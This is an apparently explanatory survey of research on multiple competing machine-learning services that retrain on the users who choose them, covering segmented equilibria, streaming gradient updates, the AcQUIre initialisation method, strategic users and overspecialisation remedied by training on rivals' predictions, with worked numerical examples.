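With the models fixed, total risk is a linear function of the usage shares. Let F be the total risk after every learner has fully retrained for a given division of usage. F is the lowest of many linear functions, which makes it concave. On a straight path between two divisions, it is therefore never below the lower of its two end values. Apart from flat stretches, this puts its local minima at the corners, where every usage share is 0 or 1. Each group then uses exactly one learner, a state called a segmented equilibrium. Saig and Rosenfeld make the same kind of argument, but with a maximum of accuracies instead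 of a minimum of risks.

Suppose two groups of equal size have ideal models 0 and 1 and divide their usage between two learners that minimize squared loss. The first group gives a fraction a of its usage to learner 1, and the second gives the same fraction to learner 2. After retraining, learner 1's model is at 1 − a and learner 2's is at a, so total risk is a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when usage is evenly split and 0 when each group has its own learner. At the even split, both models are at 0.5, so neither group has a reason to move. But if a rises to 0.6, the models move to 0.4 and 0.6. The first group's risk is then 0.16 with learner 1 and 0.36 with learner 2, so it shifts further towards learner 1. The second group shifts further towards learner 2 for the same reason.

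A corner, where each group uses only one learner, is stable if every group strictly prefers its current learner after the learners retrain, and unstable if any group would rather switch. When a group's risk depends only on how far a learner's model is from the group's ideal model, many divisions of the groups cannot be stable. For example, if the ideal models lie along a line, one learner cannot keep two outer groups while a rival keeps the group between them.

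The flat stretches of F allow one exception, which Dean and colleagues call a balanced equilibrium. If risks are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere), a group can stably divide its usage among learners only if they all have the ideal model for that group, not just equally good ones. An arbitrarily small change in the groups' risks can destroy a balanced equilibrium.

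Even without such a change, stability depends on how users and learners update. In one example, both groups have the same ideal model and both learners' models approach it, but one learner starts with a small error. That learner's risk shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, and each round it loses usage in proportion to its risk. Since the sum of 1/t grows without limit, the learner eventually loses all its users, even though its model ends up as good as the other learner's.

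Segmentation therefore depends on groups needing different models. If one model were ideal for every group, the theorem would not imply that the groups separate.

### A stable division can be a bad one

As in the interval example, the two-sided adjustment is a form of k-means clustering, here with groups as the data points and models as the cluster centres. Finding the division with the lowest total risk is NP-hard, even with two learners and squared loss, if models can have any number of parameters. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that stays manageable as the problem grows. If the number of learners k and the number of parameters d are fixed, a known algorithm takes time proportional to n^(kd) for n groups, which is n^30 with three learners and ten parameters. Groups and learners that follow only their immediate interests can't be expected to find the best division,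 and they may settle in a much worse one.

Suppose three groups have ideal models 0, 1 and 6 and make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. The loss is again the squared distance from the ideal. There are three ways to divide the groups between two learners so that each learner has users:

| Who shares a learner | Models | Risk for group at 0 | Risk for group at 1 | Risk for group at 6 | Total risk | Stable? |
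|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups at 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.225 | Yes |
| Groups at 1 and 6 | 0 and 1.91 | 0 | 0.83 | 16.7 | 2.05 | Yes |
| Groups at 0 and 6 | 1 and 1.09 | 1.19 | 0 | 24.1 | 2.95 | No |
| All three (only one learner) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.0025 | 24.5 | 2.95 | – |

The second division has about nine times the total risk of the first, but no group wants to leave its learner. The group at 1 has a risk of 0.83 and would have a risk of 1 with the other learner. The group at 6 is badly served, but the other model is even farther away. Average risk would fall if the group at 1 joined the group at 0, but its members would have a worse model until the learners retrained.

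With these group sizes, this division is both stable and inferior if the small group's ideal is anywhere between about 2.66 and 6.5. Beyond 6.5, the small group pulls the shared model so far that the group at 1 leaves. The smaller the third group, the worse a stable state can be. With shares of 49%, 49% and 2%, a stable division can have almost 51 times the lowest total risk. (Dean and colleagues make the same point with a similar example, but they put the second model in a place from which retraining would move it.)

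The models' starting positions determine which state the market reaches. If every group moves to the nearer model, starting positions of −0.5 and 2 lead to the bad division, while 0.5 and 3 lead to the best one.

The ranking of the divisions also depends on the measure. In the best division, the models have whole-population risks of 3.25 and 27.45, because the model at 6 is almost useless to 90% of people. In the bad division, the risks are 4.05 and 3.69. The average whole-population risk of the two models is therefore lower in the bad division, even though users' loss there is nine times as high.

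### What a second learner adds

Once learners have fully retrained, the total risk at any resting state is no higher than that of the best single model. Retraining gives each learner the model with the lowest risk for its own users, so those users are served at least as well as they would be by the best single model. In the example, even the bad division has a lower total risk than the single learner's 2.95.

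Dean and colleagues also study a learner that splits into two identical copies, each with half of every group's usage. They prove that if at least one of the learner's groups did not already have its ideal model, the new state is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the market to a state with strictly lower total risk.

Suppose the single learner at 1.05 splits into two copies, which move by chance to 1.04 and 1.06. If each group chooses the nearer copy, the groups at 0 and 1 go to the lower one and the group at 6 goes to the higher one. Retraining then brings the market to the best division, and total risk falls from 2.95 to 0.225. But risk rises from 0.0025 to 0.25 for the group at 1, which had an almost ideal model before the split.

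Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation with 50 groups. They started with two learners, then repeatedly let the market settle and split a randomly chosen learner until there were as many learners as groups. Total risk fell as they added learners, but the risk for some groups rose. The simulation leaves out the effect of splitting limited data among more learners, which made extra learners harmful in some of the Stanford simulations.

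### Simulations with census data and noise

In a more realistic example, Dean and colleagues used 2018 census data from California. Three learners used linear regression to predict the logarithm of people's commuting time from demographic details, education, income and means of transport. The users were six racial groups, ranging from 1.2% to 61% of the population. Each group at first divided its usage almost equally among the learners but ended up using just one. Total risk fell throughout, though the risks of individual groups and learners did not always fall.

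The simulation used real census records, but its groups chose between services by a rule that fits the theorem. It shows that real differences between groups are enough to separate them under that rule, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

Dean and colleagues ran a smaller simulation with three equal groups and two learners. Without noise, different small disturbances led to each of the three possible divisions. When they added random errors to the models or trained them on samples, the paths changed but the market still settled near a segmented state.

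Some real markets look segmented too. In the music streaming figures that Dean and colleagues cite, most users in China used Tencent, most in Mexico used Spotify and most in the Middle East and North Africa used Anghami, while no single service dominated in the United States, India or Russia. They claim only that retraining can reinforce this division, not that it is the main cause, since network effects and deliberate competition also shape such markets.

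### How much depends on the assumptions

Dean and colleagues assume convex risks, which holds for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks. The proof that total risk never rises does not use this assumption, and F is concave even without it. But convexity ensures that a learner that keeps reducing its risk reaches the best model for its current users. A neural network can settle on a worse one, so for neural networks the theorem does not guarantee that the resting states match the minima of F.

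Unlimited data is a stronger assumption. In this model, a group never benefits from sharing a learner with people whose ideal model is different. But with Saig and Rosenfeld's photographs, each group got a more accurate model when the learner also had the other group's images, so splitting the groups between two learners would have made the models less accurate for both. Su and Dean note that models of this kind do not cover data that arrive one user at a time.

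People can also choose a service for reasons other than accuracy. According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), users of a speaker-verification or medical diagnosis system may stay if it classifies them correctly, whereas applicants for loans or jobs may stay if they are approved. An applicant who would not repay a loan does worst with the most accurate lender, because that lender is the most likely to reject them.

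### Users who want a favourable decision

*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (Shekhtman and Dean, 2024) studies users who all want a positive decision, whether or not they deserve one. Each user goes to the service that gives them the most favourable decision, or to none if all would reject them. The services still retrain to reduce errors on the users they observe. Total risk can now rise when users move, because an undeserving user gains by finding a service that wrongly accepts them.

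As a result, the market may never settle. Shekhtman and Dean's example has two services and five users, described by two features:

| Users | Features | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest users | (1, 1) | Accept |
| First cheat | (1, −1) | Reject |
| Second cheat | (−1, 1) | Reject |
| Third cheat | (−1, −1) | Reject |

Service A at first accepts anyone whose first feature is positive, and service B anyone whose second feature is positive. The first cheat therefore uses A, the second uses B, and the third uses neither. Service A's only users are then the honest ones and the first cheat, who differ in the second feature, so A retrains to accept anyone whose second feature is positive. B likewise switches to the first feature. The services have now swapped rules, so the first two cheats swap services, and the cycle repeats forever.

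A single rule could classify all five users correctly, but each service forgets the cheat it has just learned to reject. The cycle ends if services also train on past data, even if they give that data much less weight. Shekhtman and Dean prove that the market then reaches a state with no errors on observed users in finitely many rounds, and that every service rejects all undeserving users. The proof assumes that some model in the class classifies everyone correctly and that a service keeps its current model unless another fits its data better. Once a service has seen a user, it never misclassifies that user again, so a new error can occur only when a user tries a service for the first time. This can happen only finitely many times because there are finitely many pairs of users and services.

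Simulations with five banks gave similar results. In one, banks tried to detect forged banknotes. Without memory, two of the five were still oscillating after the tenth round, while with memory the market settled after four. Another used 10,000 applications for bank accounts, some of them fraudulent, and nothing changed after the seventh round if the banks had memory. Before this test, Shekhtman and Dean removed the applications that a fitted model misclassified, so that a perfect classifier would exist. The result is therefore weak evidence about fraud that resembles honest behaviour, where remembering past cases cannot remove every error.

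Their definition of an error-free state also leaves out some harm. It counts errors only on people who use a service, so a market that rejects everyone qualifies. An honest applicant whom every bank rejects stops applying, and no bank then gets the data that would correct the mistake.

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes another kind of cycle, in which many institutions compete and users can fake their information. When institutions relax their standards, more users cheat. The institutions then become stricter, which can push users to improve their real qualifications, especially if rejected applicants get help improving.

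## Services that learn from one user at a time, and where their models start

Dean and colleagues assume that a learner retrains on the average loss of all its observed users at once. Many online services instead adjust their models a little after each user. Su and Dean study learners that work this way without sharing data or coordinating. They prove that the models settle where no small change would further reduce experienced loss, which they use to measure success. That state can be far from the best one, so the outcome depends on where the models start. Bose, Curmei and colleagues (2023), in *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users*, give a method for choosing the starting models.

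### One user, one step

Su and Dean call their procedure multi-learner streaming gradient descent. Round t goes as follows:

1. A user x arrives, drawn at random from a fixed population.
2. The user picks the learner with the lowest loss ℓ(x, θᵢ), except for the random share z of the time.
3. The chosen learner receives the user's data and changes its model to θᵢ − ηₜ·∇ℓ(x, θᵢ).
4. All other models stay as they are, and the next user chooses from the updated set.

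The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss for this user rises fastest, and ηₜ is the step size. On the interval from 0 to 1 with squared loss, the new model is θ + 2η(x − θ). With η = 0.1, a learner at 0.4 that receives a user at 0.1 moves to 0.34. The learner can then delete the user's data, which saves memory and may help with privacy.

It isn't obvious that this procedure converges. In Dean and colleagues' model, a small enough gradient step always lowers a learner's average risk over its observed users, so total risk never rises. But a step based on a single user can raise total risk. Suppose two learners are at 0.25 and 0.75, the best positions when everyone picks the nearer model. If a user at 0 arrives and η is 0.05, the left-hand learner moves to 0.225, and experienced loss rises from 0.0208 to 0.0211.

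Each step also changes which users the other learners will get. Narang and colleagues note that when several learners each follow their own gradient, their models often cycle or diverge, as the services in Shekhtman and Dean's example did.

Experienced loss is also not a convex function of the models, so updates that steadily reduce it may not reach its lowest value. On the interval, the loss is 1/48 when the models are at 0.25 and 0.75, and it stays the same if they swap places. Halfway between these two arrangements, both models are at 0.5 and the loss is 1/12.

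### Why the moving boundary does no harm

When a learner changes its model slightly, experienced loss changes because the learner's existing users get better or worse predictions and because some users near the boundary between two learners switch. The effect of switching seems harder to work out, because it depends on the rivals' models, which the learner doesn't know.

But two models are equally good for users at the boundary between them, so switching hardly affects those users' loss. With models at 0.4 and 0.5, the boundary is at 0.45. Moving the left-hand model to 0.38 improves predictions for its existing users, which lowers experienced loss by 0.00297. It also moves the boundary to 0.44, and the users who switch lower the loss by only another 0.000012. A move half as large roughly halves the reduction from existing users, to 0.00153, but cuts the reduction from switching to less than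 a quarter, to 0.0000028, so for very small moves only the effect on existing users matters.

Su and Dean prove this in general. Let aᵢ be the share of the population for whom learner i has the best model. Then the gradient of experienced loss with respect to model i is

(1 − z)·aᵢ·[average ∇ℓ over the users for whom i is best] + (z/k)·[average ∇ℓ over all users]

This is also the average gradient that learner i receives per round. The arriving user chooses carefully and finds learner i best with probability (1 − z)·aᵢ, and picks learner i at random with probability z/k. So on average, each learner's step reduces the experienced loss of the whole market, although the learner uses only its own users' data.

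### The theorem and its conditions

Experienced loss converges to some value with probability 1 under three conditions:

- No two learners have identical models.
- The loss is non-negative, convex and smooth in the model's parameters, and its gradient never exceeds a fixed limit.
- The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum.

The models themselves also converge to the set of stationary points, where the gradient of experienced loss is zero, if four more conditions hold:

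- The step size is c/t for some constant c.
- Users' data have a continuous density on a bounded region.
- Few users are nearly indifferent. For any two different models and any small enough d, the users whose two losses differ by less than d fill a volume of at most d.
- The set of stationary points is closed and bounded.

The proof bounds the change in experienced loss in each round by the sum of the expected progress, a penalty proportional to ηₜ², and noise that averages to zero. The penalties have a finite sum, so the loss must settle. Su and Dean also show that no learner can keep a large gradient forever. Each learner's gradient is weighted by how often users pick it, so a learner with a large gradient must still be getting a reasonable number of users. It will then probably take enough steps to lower experienced loss by a fixed amount, which can happen only finitely many times if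 the loss settles.

Su and Dean's interval example does not quite meet these conditions. With models at 0.25 and 0.75, the nearly indifferent users fill a length of 2d, not d, although the proof seems to need only some fixed multiple of d. The last condition also fails when z = 0. If one learner is at 0.5 and the other is anywhere above 1.5, every user picks the learner at 0.5, so the other never moves and users are no better off than with a single service. These stationary points stretch to infinity. A random share above zero removes them, because random visitors pull the distant model back towards the users.

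Narang and colleagues later proved convergence for their habit rule by comparing the models' path with a smooth descent down the gradient. They allow other step sizes, as long as the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum, but they assume that the models stay within a bounded region.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it assumes that the population of users doesn't change. Steps that shrink like 1/t also make a model respond less and less to each new user. A service whose users' tastes change would need to stop shrinking its steps, and the theorem would then no longer apply. Also, t counts users across the whole market, so a service with no contact with its rivals could only estimate it.

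### Why softmax choice breaks the argument

Under softmax there is no sharp boundary. A small change in one model slightly changes the choices of all users, including those who are far from indifferent. Let pᵢ be the probability that a user picks learner i, and let ℓ̄ be the average loss that this user can expect across all learners, weighted by these probabilities. The gradient of experienced loss with respect to model i is then the average over users of

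pᵢ · [1 − s(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)] · ∇ℓᵢ

The learner can't calculate this, because ℓ̄ depends on its rivals' losses. The term in brackets can also be negative, which happens when learner i's loss for some user is more than 1/s above ℓ̄. Experienced loss would then fall if learner i became worse for that user, because the user would be less likely to choose it. An ordinary gradient step instead reduces learner i's loss for that user, so Su and Dean leave this case unproved.

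They did try the procedure with softmax users on census data, at s = 0, 0.5 and 1, and the models, losses and accuracies all settled. A likely explanation is that the learners' average steps still descend a shared function, but a different one:

−(1/s) · average over users of log[exp(−sℓ₁) + … + exp(−sℓₖ)]

The function's gradient with respect to model i is the average of pᵢ·∇ℓᵢ, which is what learner i receives per round. The function lies below experienced loss by at most log(k)/s. For three learners, the gap is at most 1.1 at s = 1 and 0.14 at s = 8, so the learners come close to minimising experienced loss when users are very selective (high s). The test used low values of s, so it provides little evidence about that case.

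### Random choice on the interval

The lemma gives the resting positions in the interval example for any random share. The left-hand learner receives half of all users. A fraction 1 − z of these come from its own half of the interval, where the average position is 0.25, and a fraction z come from the whole interval, where it is 0.5. The model settles at the average of this mixture, 0.25 + 0.25z, and the other model at 0.75 − 0.25z. Experienced loss is then

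1/48 + z(2 − z)/16

| Random share z | Models | Loss if a user picks the nearer model | Experienced loss | Loss of either model over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.146 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.123 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 and 0.625 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.081 | 0.086 |
| 1 | both 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The models move towards the middle, which limits the loss caused by random choice. If they had stayed at 0.25 and 0.75, experienced loss at z = 0.2 would be 0.046 instead of 0.043.

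In this example, a single model at 0.5 has a loss of 1/12. Relative to that, specialisation lowers experienced loss by (1 − z)²/16 and raises each model's loss over the whole population by the same amount (last two columns).

### Separate data against pooled data

Su and Dean tested the procedure on two datasets. The first was MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. They kept the 200 most-rated films and 69,474 users, summarised each user's tastes in five numbers, and had each learner predict that user's ratings. The second was 2018 census data for 47,777 people in Alabama aged 16 to 90. The learners predicted from 16 characteristics whether each person was employed, and Su and Dean held back a fifth of the people for testing.

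Three learners competed in each market, with random shares from 0 to 1. For comparison, Su and Dean ran markets with pooled data, where every learner took a step for every user, whichever learner the user had chosen. Users experienced a lower loss with separate data when they chose well, but with pooled data when they chose nearly at random.

Pooled learners all train on the same people and approach the same model, so users gain nothing from choosing between them. Learners with separate data can specialise, which helps users who find the right one. But with three separate learners, each gets only about a third of the data and takes only a third of the steps. Those steps aren't larger to compensate, because step size shrinks with the total number of users in the market.

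The advantage of pooling is therefore speed. At a stationary point with convex losses, users do at least as well as with the best single model, for the same reason as in the group models. On the interval, separate data are better in the long run at any random share below 1. In a new market, or one where tastes change quickly, the models may never reach that long-run state.

This is a narrow test of data sharing, because every pooled learner gave every user's data the same weight. Firms with a shared pool could also sort the data and train several specialised models on it, which might combine the advantages of both arrangements, but Su and Dean did not test this.

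### More services, narrower models

With the census data, Su and Dean also varied the number of learners. They compared each model's accuracy on the users for whom it was the best choice with its accuracy on the whole population. When all users chose well, accuracy on those users was higher than with pooled data and rose as the number of learners increased from two to four to six. Accuracy on the whole population was lower than with pooled data and sometimes fell as training went on.

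Su and Dean then trained for 2,000 rounds per learner to give larger markets time to settle. With more learners, accuracy was again higher on the models' own users and lower on the whole population, both at z = 0 and at z = 0.1. But when the number of rounds did not grow with the number of learners, going from two learners to four at z = 0.1 lowered accuracy even on the models' own users. Su and Dean suggest that each learner had too little data. Splitting a fixed supply of users also made crowded markets worse in the Stanford simulations.

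As with the hand postures in the Stanford simulations, part of the gain in each model's accuracy on its own users comes from the choice rule, because users already know whether they are employed. The film ratings are a more natural test because people can often tell which service suits their taste without knowing how they would rate each film.

Su and Dean also tried giving learners data from six users per round instead of one, which made the steps less noisy and improved the results. They compare choosing the number of services to a regulator's decision about how far to favor accuracy for a model's own users over accuracy for everyone else.

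### Why the starting models matter

Streaming updates, like the group models, can end in a poor stable state. Narang and colleagues find that when users follow habit less than half the time, there may be several resting states, and the starting models determine which one the market reaches.

Bose and colleagues look for good initial models for the services. They consider n users and k services, where each user picks the service with the lowest loss, and they aim to minimise the total of these losses. This is Su and Dean's objective with z = 0, summed over users instead of averaged. The problem is hard because a provider usually knows little about users' preferences until it offers them something. Even then, it learns only how well the service they chose suits them, which is called bandit feedback.

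### Choosing the first users

Bose and colleagues' method, AcQUIre, builds the services one at a time:

1. Pick one user uniformly at random, find the ideal model for that user, and launch it as the first service.
2. Let all users choose among the existing services, and record each user's loss on the service they chose.
3. Draw a user with probability proportional to that loss, find their ideal model, and launch it as a new service.
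4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k services.

The provider needs one number from every user in each round and detailed data from only k users in total. It might offer those users discounts or free subscriptions in return. The existing services don't change while new ones are added, so the additions can't raise any user's loss.

The three groups from the previous section, with ideal models 0, 1 and 6 and shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, show why it helps to sample the second user according to loss. If there are two services and the first user comes from the group at 0, the group at 1 has a loss of 1 and the group at 6 a loss of 36. Multiplied by the groups' shares, these losses become 0.45 and 3.6, so the second user comes from the small group with probability 3.6/4.05, or 89%. Averaged over all possible first picks, the chance that one service starts at 6 and the other at 0 or 1 is 88%,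 and retraining then leads to the best division. If both users were drawn uniformly, the chance of getting exactly one from the small group would be only 18%.

### The guarantee

The method generalises k-means++, a standard way of choosing starting points for k-means clustering. K-means++ picks its first centre at random from the data points, then picks each further one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest existing centre. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved in 2007 that, with these starting centres, the expected sum of squared distances from each data point to its nearest centre is at most 8(2 + log k) times the lowest possible sum. There is no such limit when all the starting centres are picked purely at random.

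In k-means++, the points are known and distance means the same thing for all of them. Bose and colleagues allow unknown preferences and a different loss function for each user, under two assumptions. A user's loss is zero only at that user's ideal model, and losses obey an approximate triangle inequality. Write Lᵢ(θ) for user i's loss from model θ, and φᵢ for user i's ideal model. For every pair of users i and j there must be a constant cᵢⱼ > 0 such that, for any model θ,

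cᵢⱼ·Lᵢ(θ) ≤ Lⱼ(θ) + Lⱼ(φᵢ)

cᵢⱼ·Lᵢ(φⱼ) ≤ Lᵢ(θ) + Lⱼ(θ)

Under the first inequality, a model that suits user j can't be very bad for user i if i's ideal model also suits j. Under the second, j's ideal model can't be very bad for i if some model suits both users. The constant is 1 for any ordinary distance and 1/2 for squared distance.

Under these assumptions, the expected total loss of the k starting services is at most K(2 + log k) times the lowest total that any k services could achieve. K depends on how similar the loss functions are within each cluster of the best division. It is computed from averages over each cluster, so a few badly matched pairs in a large cluster raise it only slightly. If all the constants equal c, K is 4/c².

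A user drawn from a cluster usually represents it fairly well. Once that user's ideal model is available, losses in the cluster fall, so the next draw is more likely to come from a different cluster. The log k term accounts for clusters from which the method draws no one.

Bose and colleagues say that their result includes the k-means++ guarantee as a special case, but for squared distance their formula gives K = 16, twice the original constant of 8. A later analysis of k-means++ that they cite lowers the original constant to 5. These are worst-case bounds, and typical results may be much better. In the three-group example, the guarantee allows a starting loss of up to 43 times the minimum, but the expected loss is about three times the minimum.

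For linear regression, the guarantee still holds with a slightly larger factor if the provider can measure losses only for a large enough sample of people in each group. Bose and colleagues also give a version for m demographic groups, which divides each user's chance of selection by the size of their group. This version limits the average loss of the worst-served group to a multiple of the lowest possible value, but that multiple grows in proportion to m.

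### How the method performed

Bose and colleagues compared AcQUIre with three other ways of picking the next user: at random, by highest loss, and by highest loss after adding random noise. They ran each method 500 times. One task used 2021 US census data to predict commuting times for 7,025 groups of people, defined mainly by where they lived. The other used MovieLens ratings from 1,000 groups of viewers with similar tastes, and tested the services on viewers the provider had collected no data from.

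On the census task, always picking the worst-served group worked well with fewer than ten services but did worse than random choice with more. AcQUIre and its version for demographic groups gave the best results overall, and the demographic version lowered every demographic group's average loss compared with random sampling weighted by group size. On the film task, picking the worst-served group again worked well with few services, adding noise helped with more, and AcQUIre did best.

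Bose and colleagues tested whether retraining erases the advantage of a good start. They let the services retrain until they stopped changing, using both k-means-style updates and Dean and colleagues' multiplicative weights. On both datasets, markets that started with AcQUIre settled faster and at a lower total loss. AcQUIre also worked about as well with small neural networks, which don't satisfy its assumptions.

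These tests did not use streaming updates, which could erase the benefit of well-chosen starting models. Su and Dean's experiments used a step size of 1/t. On the interval, the first user, at position x, would then move the chosen model from θ to 2x − θ, twice the distance from the model to the user. Learners would have to begin with much smaller steps to keep the benefit.

Another weakness of sampling in proportion to loss is that a user with very unusual tastes, or one whose loss the provider has measured wrongly, is especially likely to get a service of their own. Bose and colleagues leave robustness to noise and outliers for future work.

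### One firm or several rivals

A single firm with several models could use AcQUIre fairly easily, because it can see all its users' losses, launch models in the required order and keep the older ones fixed in the meantime. Bose and colleagues give the example of Netflix, which they say has about 1,300 recommendation models, each filling a row of suggestions on the home page. The row a viewer picks a film from shows which model suits them.

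Bose and colleagues suggest that independent providers could also cooperate on their starting models, or that a social planner could coordinate them, but do not analyse whether rivals would want to cooperate. To sample users in proportion to their losses, someone would have to combine records from every firm. Existing firms would also have to stop retraining while new ones entered. A new firm acting alone cannot see its rivals' losses, but it could advertise for dissatisfied customers. This would come close to the right sampling if people's chance of responding were proportional to their loss.

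The three-group example shows why firms might refuse even if they had the data. In the bad stable division, one learner serves 45% of users and the other serves the 55% in the groups at 1 and 6. In the best division, one learner serves 90% and the other serves only the 10% at 6. Total loss is about nine times lower in the best division, but the firm that takes the small group has far fewer users than either firm has in the bad one. A firm that owned both models would not face this conflict, because it would keep all the users either way.

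Rivals could compensate the firm that takes the small group, but an agreement about which customers each firm will serve might break competition law. A regulator could run the procedure instead, but it would need loss data from all the firms and the power to decide where their models start. It would also have to act early, because Bose and colleagues' guarantee covers new services, not a market that has already settled.

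## Models that fail outside their own user base, and learning from rivals' predictions

Su and Dean, like Bose and colleagues, judge a market by experienced loss. Narang and colleagues instead judge each model by its risk over the whole population, and they assume that users follow habit part of the time. They prove that if users follow habit at least half the time, a learner can end up with a model that is arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even though some single model has a low average loss. To prevent this, they propose that such a learner train partly on its rivals' predictions.

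### What habit changes

Under the habit rule, a learner always gets some data from the people who favour it, however bad its model is. But it gets data from people who favour a rival only if its model is already the best for them, and retraining on its existing users can make that less likely.

Experienced loss can't reveal this problem, so Narang and colleagues compare a model's loss on its observed users with its loss on all users. A large gap indicates overspecialisation.

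A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how the gap arises. Half the users have features (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). Each model has two weights, and its prediction is the sum of each weight times the matching feature. The true weights are (1, 10), so the correct answer is 1 for the first half and 10 for the second. The loss is the squared error. Learner A is the favourite of the first half and learner B of the second. Both models start at (0, 0), and users who find the two equally good go to their favourite.

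Every user that A receives has a second feature of zero, so A's second weight never changes. A's model reaches (1, 0) and B's reaches (0, 10). A has zero loss on its own users but a loss of 100 on B's, which averages to 50 over all users. The model (1, 10) would have zero loss on all users. A's own data can't reveal the problem, because they fit any second weight equally well.

Random choice would solve this problem. If a fifth of choices were random, a tenth of the second half's visits would go to A, and each would move A's second weight towards 10. Habit causes overspecialisation only when people with the same favourite also have similar needs. If half of each type favoured A instead, its loyal users would be a representative sample of the population, and A would learn both weights.

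### A proof that the gap can be arbitrarily large

Theorem 2 in Narang and colleagues applies to learners that update after each user, under much the same conditions as Su and Dean's convergence theorem. Take any habit share h of at least one half and any two positive numbers ε < Γ. Then there is a market in which

- some single model has a whole-population risk of at most ε, and
- the learners' models converge to a unique resting state in which some learner has a whole-population risk of at least Γ.

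The proof uses a market with two groups and two learners. Each user has one feature x, drawn uniformly from between −√3 and √3, so it has mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is Cx for the first group, which makes up a fraction α of the population, and −x for the second. The first group prefers learner 1, and the second prefers learner 2. Each model predicts θx for some slope θ, so its risk for a group is the squared difference between θ and that group's true slope.

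If each learner fits its own group, the models are C and −1. Learner 1 then has a whole-population risk of (1 − α)(C + 1)². The best single model has a risk of α(1 − α)(C + 1)², which is smaller by a factor of α. Setting C = √(Γ + ε) − 1 and α = ε/(Γ + ε) gives the risks in the theorem. With ε = 1 and Γ = 99, for example, C is 9 and the first group makes up 1% of users:

| Model | Slope | Risk for the 1% group | Risk for the 99% group | Whole-population risk |
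|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 at rest | 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
| Learner 2 at rest | −1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Best single model | −0.9 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The best single model has a low average risk only because the group it fails is tiny. Making Γ larger with the same ε in the proof requires making that group even smaller. No single model serves both groups well in this market, unlike in the example with learners A and B, where one model was perfect for everyone. At the resting state, every user gets a perfect prediction, so experienced loss is zero. This outcome, presented as a failure in the theorem, is the best possible one for users as long as both services stay open and people keep choosing the right one.

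(Strictly, the construction breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, since answers that lie exactly on two lines don't have a continuous density. A little noise in the answers would probably repair this.)

### Why the proof stops at one half

The proof must also show that the market can't settle anywhere else. Everyone in a group has the same true slope, so all members who choose on quality pick the same learner. That leaves four ways to divide these users between the learners.

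Suppose first that all quality-driven users pick learner 1. Learner 2 then receives only habitual users from the second group and settles at −1, which is perfect for that group. The group's quality-driven members would then switch to learner 2, so this is not a resting state. The same argument rules out all quality-driven users picking learner 2.

In the third division, each group's quality-driven members pick the other group's favourite. If h is above one half, however, most of each group's visits still go to its own favourite. Learner 1's data then contain a higher proportion of the first group than learner 2's do, which makes learner 1's model the better one for that group, and the quality-driven members switch back. Only the fourth division is left, in which everyone uses their favourite. (At exactly one half, the crossed division would give both learners identical data and identical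 models. The theorem includes this case, but the proof doesn't rule it out.)

When h is below one half, the crossed division can persist. With h = 0.3 and the numbers in the table, the models would settle at about −0.96 for learner 1 and −0.77 for learner 2. Learner 2's model is then slightly better for the first group and learner 1's for the second, so nobody who chooses on quality wants to switch. The division in which everyone uses their favourite is also a resting state, and the starting models determine which of the two the market reaches.

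| Resting state at h = 0.3 | Whole-population risk (learners 1 and 2) | Experienced loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses their favourite | 99 and 1 | 0 |
| Quality-driven users are crossed over | 0.99 and 1.01 | 0.98 |

The crossed state scores far better on whole-population risk but worse on experienced loss, because both models now fail the small group. The theorem stops at a habit share of one half because the outcome is no longer unique. Overspecialisation can still happen below that point, as it did at a habit share of 0.3 in Narang and colleagues' experiments.

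### Training on rivals' predictions

An overspecialised learner has no data from the people it fails, but it may be able to find out what its rivals would predict for them. Training one model on another's outputs is known as knowledge distillation. Narang and colleagues call their version probing. It has an offline stage, which takes place once:

1. The learner samples n inputs from the whole population. It needs only the users' features, not the correct answers.
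2. For each input, it chooses which models to query and collects their predictions.
3. It takes the median prediction as the label and stores the pair.

The learner then goes back to serving users. Whenever a user picks it, it updates its model on that user's data as before. In every round, whoever the user picked, it also draws one stored pair at random and takes a second step:

θ ← θ − η·p·(∇ℓ + λθ)

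Here η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the stored pair, and p sets the weight of the borrowed labels. The term λθ is a standard penalty that keeps the model's parameters small. A learner's own data count in proportion to its share of users, so for a learner with a fifth of users, p = 0.2 gives its own data and the borrowed labels equal weight.

The models still converge under the same kind of conditions as before, even when the labels are bad. Bad labels only change where the models settle.

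The method assumes that inputs are easy to get and correct answers are not. For example, a streaming service knows the cast and genre of every film and roughly who lives in a country, but not which films a non-subscriber would enjoy. For a language model, the inputs are prompts, which a company can generate or collect from public websites.

### Four situations in which the labels are good enough

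How much the labels help depends on their average squared error over the whole population, B. Narang and colleagues bound B in four situations, where ε is the risk of the best single model, R is the largest possible length of a user's feature vector, and r is a distance between models:

| Situation | What the learner must know | What must be true of the queried models | Whom it queries | Bound on B |
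|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good majority | Nothing | More than half are within r of the best single model | Everyone | 2R²r² + 2ε |
| Market leader | Who the leader is | The leader's whole-population risk is at most ξ | The leader | ξ |
| Partial knowledge | A promising subset of rivals | More than half of the subset are within r of the best single model | The subset | 2R²r² + 2ε |
| Known preferences | Each sampled user's favourite | Each model is the best one for the users who favour it | That user's favourite | ε |

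(The first and third bounds follow the proof in the appendix. The paper's own summary leaves out the first factor of 2.)

The median protects against bad models as long as they are a minority. If more than half the predictions for an input lie in some range, so does the median of all the predictions, however extreme the others are.

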